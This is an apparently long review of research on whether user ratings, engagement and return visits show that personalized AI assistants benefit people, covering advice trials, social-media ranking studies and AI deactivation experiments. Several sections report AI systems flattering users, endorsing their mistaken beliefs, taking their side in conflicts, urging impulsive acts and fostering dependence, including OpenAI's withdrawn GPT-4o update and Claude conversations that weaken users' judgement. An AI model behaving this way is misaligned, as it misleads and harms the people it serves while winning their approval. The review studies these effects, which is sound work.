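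Personalization could help with part of the problem. An assistant with a stored medical history would not need the user to mention her asthma. But people also left out symptoms, and notes from earlier conversations would not include new ones, so the assistant would still have to ask.

### A trial that randomized personalization

Bean and colleagues measured how well people understood an invented case. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial followed 2,302 UK adults who asked about their own lives, each choosing to discuss health, career or relationships. They answered 16 questions about that part of their lives, completed questionnaires about mood, sleep, anxiety and general well-being, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The trial randomly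 varied whether the assistant knew anything about them.

The researchers wrote eight versions of the adviser, covering every combination of three features:

- personal information about the user, or none;
- instructions that stressed safety, or minimal safety instructions;
- instructions to suggest concrete actions, or only general advice.

In the conditions with personal information, the prompt included the user's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. Participants in a ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered the questionnaires again and said whether they had followed the advice.

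Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had received advice about hobbies. Giving the assistant personal information raised the figure for personal problems from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two features made no clear difference. The personalized assistant did not give more advice than the generic one, so Luettgau and colleagues think its advice may have suited people's situations better.

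More than 60% of people followed advice even on high-stakes decisions, such as hard-to-reverse ones about a job or a relationship. If personalization makes people more willing to act on whatever an assistant suggests, it will increase the effects of bad advice as well as good, so following advice is not a benefit in itself.

To measure the effects on people's lives, the researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score, taken before the conversation, immediately after it, and at the follow-up. The scores can show both whether a group's well-being rose or fell over time and whether it rose or fell more than another group's, two results that are easy to confuse.

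Suppose the hobby group and the advice group both start at 50 points. Immediately after the conversation, the hobby group is at 54 and the advice group at 51, so the advice group is three points behind even though neither group feels worse than before. Three weeks later, both groups are back at 50, so they are level but neither is better off than at the start.

The trial's main results are differences of this second kind. Each figure below is one group's change in well-being from the start minus another group's, in units of the combined score.

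| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat, immediately afterwards | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Personal advice against hobby chat, at follow-up | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalized advice against hobby chat, at follow-up | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Personalized advice against generic advice, at follow-up | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

Luettgau and colleagues sometimes describe the first result as a fall in well-being, but the same gap would appear if talking about hobbies had cheered people up more. They also report that these conversations gave people a temporary lift, and that well-being was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up.

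Personalized advice therefore left people slightly better off than generic advice, but no better off than a chat about gardening or football. The follow-up figures are consistent with generic advice leaving people slightly worse off than the hobby group, and personalization making up the difference. Luettgau and colleagues interpret the figures similarly. They think discussing a problem did people slight harm, and that personal information reduced the harm without adding a benefit.

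Personalized advice did participants no more or less good than talking about a hobby with an AI. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether any of these conversations was better than none.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not. But this was just as true in the hobby group, so it may only mean that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and neither personal advice nor personalization made this more or less common. A filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply, so an ordinary chatbot might do slightly worse.

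A second trial should confirm the benefit of personalization before anyone relies on it. The intervals for following advice and for well-being both have lower ends close to zero, and personal information was one of three features that the researchers tested, alone and in combination. Participants also reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have remembered it better when it mentioned their own circumstances. However, the assistant had only some survey answers and a single conversation. An assistant with a year of stored conversations might have larger effects, good or bad.

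At the follow-up, participants also rated whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better. Their ratings were about the same for personal advice as for hobby chats, consistent with the well-being scores. Following the advice was associated with a rating 1.09 points higher on a five-point scale when the advice was personalized and 0.90 points higher when it was generic, so these ratings slightly favoured personalization too.

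### Advice that takes the user's side

The adviser in the UK trial was not instructed to flatter anyone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of an assistant taking the user's side, as it did for the man who quarrelled with his sister.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models approved of their actions in 51% of cases on average. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved of the user's actions about 48% more often than human advisers did.

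Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much approval changed their answers, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

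| Effect of an approving reply | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

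In every experiment, people preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. A developer who compared the two chatbots by users' ratings or plans to return would choose the approving one. Participants often called that chatbot "objective" or "fair", and the more objective they thought an adviser was, the more its approval affected them. Replies written in a warm style had no more influence than neutral ones. People who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but its influence on them was the same.

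The experiments measured intentions, which people do not always act on. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after approving advice. This analysis was exploratory and does not show what happened to the relationships.

The comparison also cannot show whether approval made people less willing to make peace or criticism made them more willing, because neither chatbot was neutral. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The distinction matters to developers, who have options besides praising or criticizing users. An assistant might get most of the benefit by describing how the sister probably saw the quarrel, which the approving replies seldom did.

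Whether the reduced willingness was bad depends on who was at fault. The forum had judged the participant wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones. A woman whose flatmate had been bullying her might have been right to stop apologizing, and the approving chatbot would then have served her better. But the 800 people were probably not all blameless, and the approving chatbot took their side regardless.

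Neither chatbot was personalized, since neither had any information about the user beyond the conversation. But an assistant tuned to one person's ratings could easily learn to take that person's side. The UK trial offers slight evidence that this would also make people more likely to follow its advice. An overall measure of sycophancy did not predict who followed the advice, but in a later exploratory analysis, people whose conversations contained more flattery followed it more often.

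### A misleading chatbot that users did not notice

Whether a computer program works is not open to argument, unlike whether someone ought to apologize. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts to repair two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

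The researchers tested each repaired program on new data and calculated:

improvement = (student's score − starting score) ÷ (best score − starting score)

If a program started at 0.50 and would reach 0.70 when fully repaired, a student who got it to 0.60 would achieve 50% of the possible improvement. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% average was not significantly different from no improvement, and some students using the agreeable chatbot made the program worse.

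Students asked both chatbots a similar proportion of mistaken questions and relied on both to a similar degree; the difference was in the chatbots' answers. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem the program did not have, received code to fix it, and spent much of the session trying to make that code run.

The students' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. Asked afterwards, half the students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only seven described one related to agreement. Several blamed themselves for a chatbot's poor performance, including a student who thought the agreeable one had done badly because their own questions were uninformed. Users who blame themselves for an assistant's failures are unlikely to give it a low rating.

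Students' ratings of the two chatbots did differ on more specific questions. They rated the corrective one significantly higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also thought their program had improved more with it and felt more engaged. This fits King and colleagues' suspicion about hospital surveys. The students could not tell which chatbot was more reliable, but they could report whether a chatbot had suggested something they had not thought of.

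The study had only 24 students, so it could have missed a modest difference in the overall ratings. It was also designed to bring out the chatbots' faults. Students first wrote down their theories about the program, and the researchers encouraged them to start from those, because the chatbots had behaved much alike in pilot tests when people simply asked what was wrong. The gap in results would therefore probably be smaller in everyday use. The corrective chatbot also had unusual help from a second model, which had access to the solutions and identified which of the student's beliefs were wrong.

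### Assistants that share the user's opinions

A personalized assistant could resemble its user in opinions, in personality or in both. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) tested the two kinds of resemblance separately with 1,000 people in the UK. Participants answered questions about their personality and their views on a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich, then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly instructed GPT-5 to argue for or against and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. They gave it no information about the participant, so any match was due to chance.

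People who shared the assistant's opinion found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying. Matching personalities had no such benefit. Extroverts and introverts liked the extroverted assistant equally well, but introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted one. In the laboratory study by Mohammed and colleagues, by contrast, people preferred an instructor that shared their gender, voice and personality to one that shared none of these. Because that instructor matched gender and voice as well as personality, the preference may have had little to do with personality.

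Participants also rated the assistant as more persuasive when it agreed with them. But surveys before and after the discussion showed that they moved further towards the assistant's position when they had initially disagreed with it, so asking them which assistant had influenced them more would have given the wrong answer.

Part of that movement may not be a real change of opinion. Someone who gives unusually strong answers the first time will tend to give milder ones ten minutes later, even without a discussion. That shift looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with her and like resistance if it agreed. Some people who already agreed with the assistant may also have been too close to the end of the scale to move further. Eder and colleagues think this limit could explain part of the difference but is unlikely to be the main reason, because only 3% of participants had reached the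 end of the scale. A group that answered the questions twice without talking to an assistant would show how much answers drift on their own. Such drift cannot explain the whole effect, because people on average moved towards whichever side the assistant had been told to argue.

The experiment shows that an assistant can get higher ratings merely by sharing the user's opinions. It does not show which assistant served people better, because a change of opinion is not in itself good or bad for someone. A developer who finds that users prefer a personalized assistant should therefore check whether it helps them more, rather than just agreeing with them more readily.

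### When ratings reverse, miss or match the outcome

| Comparison | What users said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or disapproving chatbot (Cheng and colleagues) | Approving one better | Approving one left people less willing to make peace |
| Assistant that agrees or disagrees (Eder and colleagues) | Agreeing one more persuasive | Disagreeing one changed opinions more |
| Agreeable or corrective chatbot (Bo and colleagues) | Equally helpful and reliable | Corrective one led to much better programs |
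| Personal advice or hobby chat (Luettgau and colleagues) | About equal | About equal |
| Personalized or generic advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Personalized slightly better, if followed | Personalized slightly better |

In the experiments on conflicts, people rated the worse advice higher because they enjoyed its approval, which also made them less willing to apologize. More approval would probably have raised the ratings and made people even less willing to apologize. The students, by contrast, got no particular pleasure from bad technical advice, but they could not recognize it, so their ratings stayed level while their results got much worse.

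The agreement in the UK trial is less reassuring than it looks, because both measures asked people how they felt. Someone in a good mood on the day of the follow-up might have given higher answers to both. The differences were also small, and a rating that tracks small differences in mood might still fail to reflect a large financial loss. But the question was a good one, because the trial asked it weeks after the conversation and it was about what the advice had done for the person rather than how good the assistant was.

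A developer cannot correct for all this by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating, because the same rise in satisfaction can accompany benefit, harm or no effect. It helps to look at how personalization has changed the answers. If a personalized assistant gains half a star over the generic one, but its transcripts show that it now endorses users' mistaken beliefs twice as often, the extra half star is probably a bad sign. If it endorses them no more often, but has stopped recommending ibuprofen to people whose kidneys cannot tolerate it, the developer has a good reason to keep the personalization, even if those users never learn what they avoided.

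## Whether what people keep using is good for them

A developer might trust continued use more than ratings, because rating an assistant takes a second and using it every day for a year takes many hours. People usually abandon a tool that wastes their time, and in a year they have plenty of chances to notice. If users return more often to a personalized assistant than to the generic one, the developer could conclude that personalization is good for them.

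Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. Social media companies have relied on this inference for years. In April 2023, Twitter chose tweets for each user by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Most of the evidence on whether people benefit from what they keep using comes from these companies' products.

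### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Even a well-meaning host cannot tell which from what guests eat alone.

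Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough. The reflective self considers whether the time is well spent, and its judgement counts as the user's real interest. For someone watching videos, the model has four quantities:

- v, the value of an average video to the reflective self while it is still interested;
- W, the value of what she could do elsewhere in the same time;
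- q, the "span", or the chance after each video that the reflective self still wants more;
- p, the "moreishness", or the chance that a video tempts the impulsive self straight into the next one.

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to tempt the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. She gets nothing from them and loses W each time. So:

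average videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows how sessions tend to go, and doesn't open the app at all if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no temptation, the woman watches ten videos and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The company then tries videos that are more tempting but no better.

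| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she would watch 19) | 0 (it would be −4) |

Each change looks like an improvement to the company until she suddenly quits. Her viewing peaks at 15 videos, when p is five-sixths and the app does her no good.

The company could also have reached 13 videos by finding material that held her interest for longer. If q rose to about 0.923 and p stayed at 0, she would watch 13 videos and gain 6.5 instead of 2. Her session is the same length in both cases.

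Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nobody is acting on impulse. Suppose a man wants to fix a dripping tap, and each video he watches takes time he values at 1. A guide in two videos, each worth 3 to him, gives a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. A series of ten videos, each worth 1.3, gives 10 × (1.3 − 1) = 3. He watches five times as many videos but benefits less, because the series takes longer to explain the repair. An assistant could have the same effect by spreading an answer over ten messages when two would have been enough.

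### When time spent is a sound guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide under two conditions: nothing on offer is very moreish, and everything has about the same value per item. If moreishness never exceeds a, and average value always lies within b of some typical value v₀, then a company that maximizes viewing costs the user at most

2b × (videos watched under the choice that is best for her) + a × (v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

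With a = 0.05, b = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and ten videos, the loss is at most 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48 out of a possible benefit of about 5, so a company in this position could safely rely on viewing time.

The company would first have to find out that it was in this position, since it cannot observe moreishness or value directly. It could ask people how much they had meant to watch and compare their answers with the log. The woman at p = 0.75 would say ten videos, but the log would show 13. It could also suggest a break. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave, temptation was probably keeping them there. Finally, it could check whether fewer people open the app when sessions are longer.

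The model's weakest point is its assumption that the reflective self's wishes are the real ones. Sugden, who doubts that people have an inner rational agent, would presumably ask why a tired person's wish for silly videos should count for less than her wish on Sunday to read more. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that tempting material isn't always bad, because the most tempting videos may also be the most enjoyable, but they still judge enjoyment from the reflective self's point of view.

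The model also assumes, in companies' favor, that the reflective self forecasts correctly, so nobody in the model keeps returning to an app that leaves them worse off overall. Return visits would then show that users are no worse off, though not how much they benefit. This holds for real people only if they forecast equally well.

### Tweets that people wanted to see

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also requested from Twitter the ten most recent tweets by the accounts each user followed. The users read all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it and how it made them feel.

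| Engagement ranking compared with the most recent tweets | Difference, in SD |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So for political tweets, the ranking that kept people longer also showed them tweets they wanted less, as the model predicts for moreish material. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred those chosen by the engagement ranking. The study took a snapshot of only ten tweets per ranking, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the sizes of these effects may differ elsewhere.

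One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each person's twenty or so tweets according to the survey answers. The resulting selection was less angry and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side remained about as common. A platform choosing from millions of tweets instead of twenty might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

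Many platforms run satisfaction surveys, but according to Kleinberg and colleagues, these produce orders of magnitude too few answers to fully replace clicks and viewing time. They suggest using surveys to learn where engagement can be trusted. If changes that increase viewing time also tend to lower survey scores, the platform should rely less on viewing time.

Surveying a chatbot's users would catch only the problems they can see. A Twitter user knows whether she wants more tweets like the one in front of her, but the students in the invented statistics course did not know which tutor was teaching them more. A survey and a log of their visits would have given the same wrong answer.

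### Four weeks without Facebook

A better test of benefit is to take the product away and see what changes. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They reported higher well-being and became less politically polarized, but knew less about the news.

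After the experiment, people who had deactivated Facebook kept using it less and put a lower money value on it. This is evidence against the assumption that users forecast correctly, because a month away should not have changed Facebook's value to people who already knew what it did for them. They may also have lost a habit or found other things to do, which would make Facebook less useful to them. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of valuing such products may overstate what users gain.

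Whether the month was good for people overall depends on what one counts as good. A hedonist would look at the rise in well-being, while someone who values knowledge in itself would also weigh the loss of news. The company's usage logs don't show how people's well-being or knowledge of the news changed.

Other studies have found less to worry about. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents between two weeks and three months later. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had feared that YouTube's recommendations were drawing them there.

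These results make it less likely that ranking by engagement changes people's politics. They are weaker evidence about whether the time was well spent, because a feed can leave someone's opinions unchanged and still take up an evening she wanted for something else. Experiments that change the ranking for only some users also can't detect how ranking affects what everybody posts.

### Products that users wish did not exist

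Even a user who perfectly predicts how a product will affect her compares it only with the alternatives she has, and a popular product can make those alternatives worse. A student who leaves TikTok while all her friends stay may miss jokes, plans and gossip, so she may keep using it even though she would rather nobody had it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this among more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. They asked active users three things:

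1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university were deactivating theirs too?
3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students deactivate, including you?

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
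| To leave when the others are leaving | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| To have everyone leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

The first answer is the usual measure of a product's value to its users, and it suggests that both apps do them a lot of good. The third answer reverses that conclusion. If a campus without TikTok counts as $0, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average student, and being the only one without it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She stays on TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked why people kept using apps they would rather live without, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

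Students might have given such answers about any technology out of dislike for big companies or for people staring at their phones. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them together, but still placed a large, positive value on them.

The sample is not typical of all users. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. The campus-wide deactivation would also go ahead only if two-thirds of students were recruited, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance that it would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were keener to have everyone leave, so participants' doubts probably made the estimated size of the trap too small.

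Like a map, an assistant that explains a recipe is about as useful whether or not the neighbours have one. But assistants can put non-users at a disadvantage. If a university marks essays against one another and most students polish theirs with AI, a student who would rather write alone may feel she has to use it too. Her daily visits would then reflect her classmates' behaviour as much as any benefit to her. A developer could check for this by asking the third question as well as the first.

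### The update that passed OpenAI's live tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

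The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial to OpenAI by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model in four ways:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
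- Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and for poor answers on subjects such as suicide.
- In a live trial, a small share of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's live trials compare thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These correspond to satisfaction, win rates and engagement, the main scores for personalized assistants. OpenAI saw no warning in any of them, and its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable figures despite the misgivings of a few experts.

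The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals over the weekend, so users' reactions had some value. They may have been more informative once far more people were using the model, or once someone was looking for a particular fault.

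The Cheng experiments on sycophancy suggest that the live trial looked good because people prefer advice that approves of what they did. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when live trials are favourable. The commitment is unusual for a company that can watch hundreds of millions of people use its product, because it lets a few testers overrule those users.

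OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, points out that a single default cannot suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to adapt the assistant to each person. But the later post reports that stored memories of the user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

### Ratings of conversations that weaken judgement

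Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI model to flag conversations in which Claude might be weakening a person's judgement, either by confirming doubtful beliefs or because the person let Claude decide what was right or wrong, make personal decisions or write personal messages.

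All three kinds of flagged conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations in general. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it does not seem to arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships higher than those about software. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs that users had already acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

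A flag meant only that harm was possible. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her landlord may be happy to let Claude decide what to say. The comparison also used different conversations, so it can't show how the same person would have rated an answer that left the decision to her. But it does show that developers can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to reveal the problem.

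An average rating would not reveal it either. In a separate sample, severe cases of Claude encouraging false beliefs made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Even if every one of those users gave a thumbs-down, the overall share of good ratings would barely change.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether training would reward such answers. They used a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and scores a chatbot's answers during training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 test conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The chosen answers weakened users' judgement about as often as Claude's answers did without this selection. So the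 preference model did not strongly show the bias found in users' ratings, but it did not reduce the behaviour either.

Some users appear to have the divided preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. In one group of conversations with signs of severe dependence, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, and kept coming back after saying they meant to act on their own. Their frequent use would make them look like some of the most loyal customers in a usage log.

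### What OpenAI says it measures

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) set out what the company counts as success. The company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and it says less time in the product is often a good sign. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It was also working on measures of long-term usefulness, which the post does not describe.

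A company that stops treating time spent as a goal no longer has that incentive to stretch an answer over ten messages. But measuring success by return visits still means inferring that people benefit from what they keep using. OpenAI makes this inference openly, saying that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want more of it and will keep subscribing. Tencent's researchers started from a similar premise when they built UXBench.

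Getting people to come back can conflict with serving them well. A tenant who learns from ChatGPT how to read a lease has got what she came for and may not need to ask about the next one. A man might ask it every evening whether his girlfriend still loves him, perhaps because no answer settles his doubt. Counting return visits would rate his conversations as more successful than hers.

Some of the changes in the same post could produce better evidence. ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. In the two-self model, the share of people who stop at that point indicates how many had stayed on impulse, so the reminder could also serve as a measurement. OpenAI had more than 90 physicians help write rubrics for complex conversations. It also planned for ChatGPT to help users think through decisions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving them an answer, so success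 would depend more on the quality of the decision than on whether the user came back.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a chatbot version of the Facebook experiment. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company, and 84% used it most often for work and other practical tasks.

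| Effect of 14 days without AI compared with one day | In SD |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Meeting people in person | +0.18 |
| Mood and broader well-being | No significant effect |
| Time spent working | No significant effect |

The effect on loneliness is small. If the groups were equally lonely at the start and their scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53% of the time.

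Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. When those in the 14-day group described their social lives, about 19% mentioned seeking more contact with people, and 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Someone who asks her mother for a recipe also gets a conversation. If she asked ChatGPT instead, the recipe might be just as good and she would probably rate it highly, but her rating wouldn't account for the missed conversation.

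When people gave up ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer than among newer users. The number of minutes they had spent on it each day made no difference. A developer therefore could not have used heavy daily use to identify the people ChatGPT was making lonelier.

The study has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though correcting for this statistically gave similar results. Nearly a fifth of the 14-day participants who finished had used AI at some point, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

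A larger gap is that Zhao and colleagues did not measure the value of the help people went without. They asked participants how long they worked, but not how much they got done or how well. Someone may have worked the same eight hours but produced a worse report, missed a mistake in a contract, or given up on a spreadsheet. They also did not count the time participants' friends and colleagues spent answering the extra questions.

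Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so by their own estimate two weeks of help was worth at most about $80 to them. But this rule excluded people who valued it more, such as a programmer who relies on it for a living or a disabled person who uses it to write. The Facebook experiment also suggests that people's estimates change once they have lived without a product. A follow-up could ask participants for a new price at the end of the two weeks, and have someone grade a sample of their work without knowing which group they were in.

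## How to measure what personalization itself adds

The ChatGPT deactivation experiment compared having AI assistants with going without them. If people felt less lonely without ChatGPT, the reason could have been its memory of them, its friendly tone, or its constant availability. To isolate the effect of memory, a developer has to keep the assistant and remove only the information it has about the user.

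The personalization effect is the difference that remains:

personalization effect = average outcome with the user's own profile − average outcome with the generic assistant

The outcome can be a star rating, an exam mark or a score on a well-being scale. The average outcomes for the personalized and unpersonalized assistants have to come from the same kind of users, which random assignment ensures, and both assistants have to run on the same model with the same rules. The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues made this comparison for personal advice, but few other studies have.

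### The effect of having any assistant

Suppose students score 60 points in an exam without an AI tutor, 66 with a generic one and 67 with a personalized one. The company can truthfully advertise that its personalized tutor adds seven points, although only one of them comes from personalization:

67 − 60 = (67 − 66) + (66 − 60)

Many trials measure only a system's total effect. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science exams either used an AI tutor or revised as usual, and those with the tutor scored 0.33 SD higher. That result helps a school decide whether to buy the tutor, but it doesn't show whether using information about each pupil contributed to the gain.

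In research on health messages, the measured benefit of tailoring depends heavily on what the tailored messages are compared with. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* found 12 studies of messages tailored to how ready the reader was to exercise. Tailored messages significantly increased exercise in all six studies that compared them with no message or an unrelated one, but in only one of the six that compared them with a generic exercise message. Three of the other five favoured tailoring, though not significantly, and small studies often miss real effects, so tailoring may have helped a little. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from getting any message about exercise. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* notes that many health projects have assumed that tailoring helps, but very few have tested what it adds.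 It cites an Iranian study of people with diabetes in which blood sugar control did not differ between those who got tailored texts, standard texts or no texts.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei that isolated the effect of personalization in an AI tutor. Pupils at ten high schools took a five-month Python programming course with the same lessons and the same chatbot tutor. Only the order of the practice problems differed. For half the pupils, an algorithm estimated each one's progress from their attempts, code edits and conversations with the chatbot, then chose the difficulty of the next problem. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In a written exam without devices, the personalized group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve,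 a randomly chosen pupil from that group would outscore one from the other group about 54% of the time.

The chatbot's answers were not themselves personalized, so a tutor that remembers its students and changes its explanations might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

### A group with somebody else's profile

An assistant that mentions a user's job and hobbies may seem more attentive, and that impression could help even if the information is useless. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, researchers applied painful heat to the forearms of 102 adults and treated the pain with a sham machine. People who believed the machine was adjusted to their genes and physiology reported more relief than people who believed it worked for everyone. Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, found that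 booklets that only looked tailored made smokers more ready to quit than standard booklets did.

A third group in the trial can separate this impression from a real match. Its members get an assistant that uses another person's profile, so:

own − generic = (own − swapped) + (swapped − generic)

The first bracket shows how much it matters that the profile belongs to the user. The second shows what an unrelated profile does, which includes both the appearance of attention and any harm from wrong information. Here are three invented sets of exam averages:

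| What is happening | Own profile | Another student's profile | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match helps | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Any profile helps | 70 | 70 | 66 |
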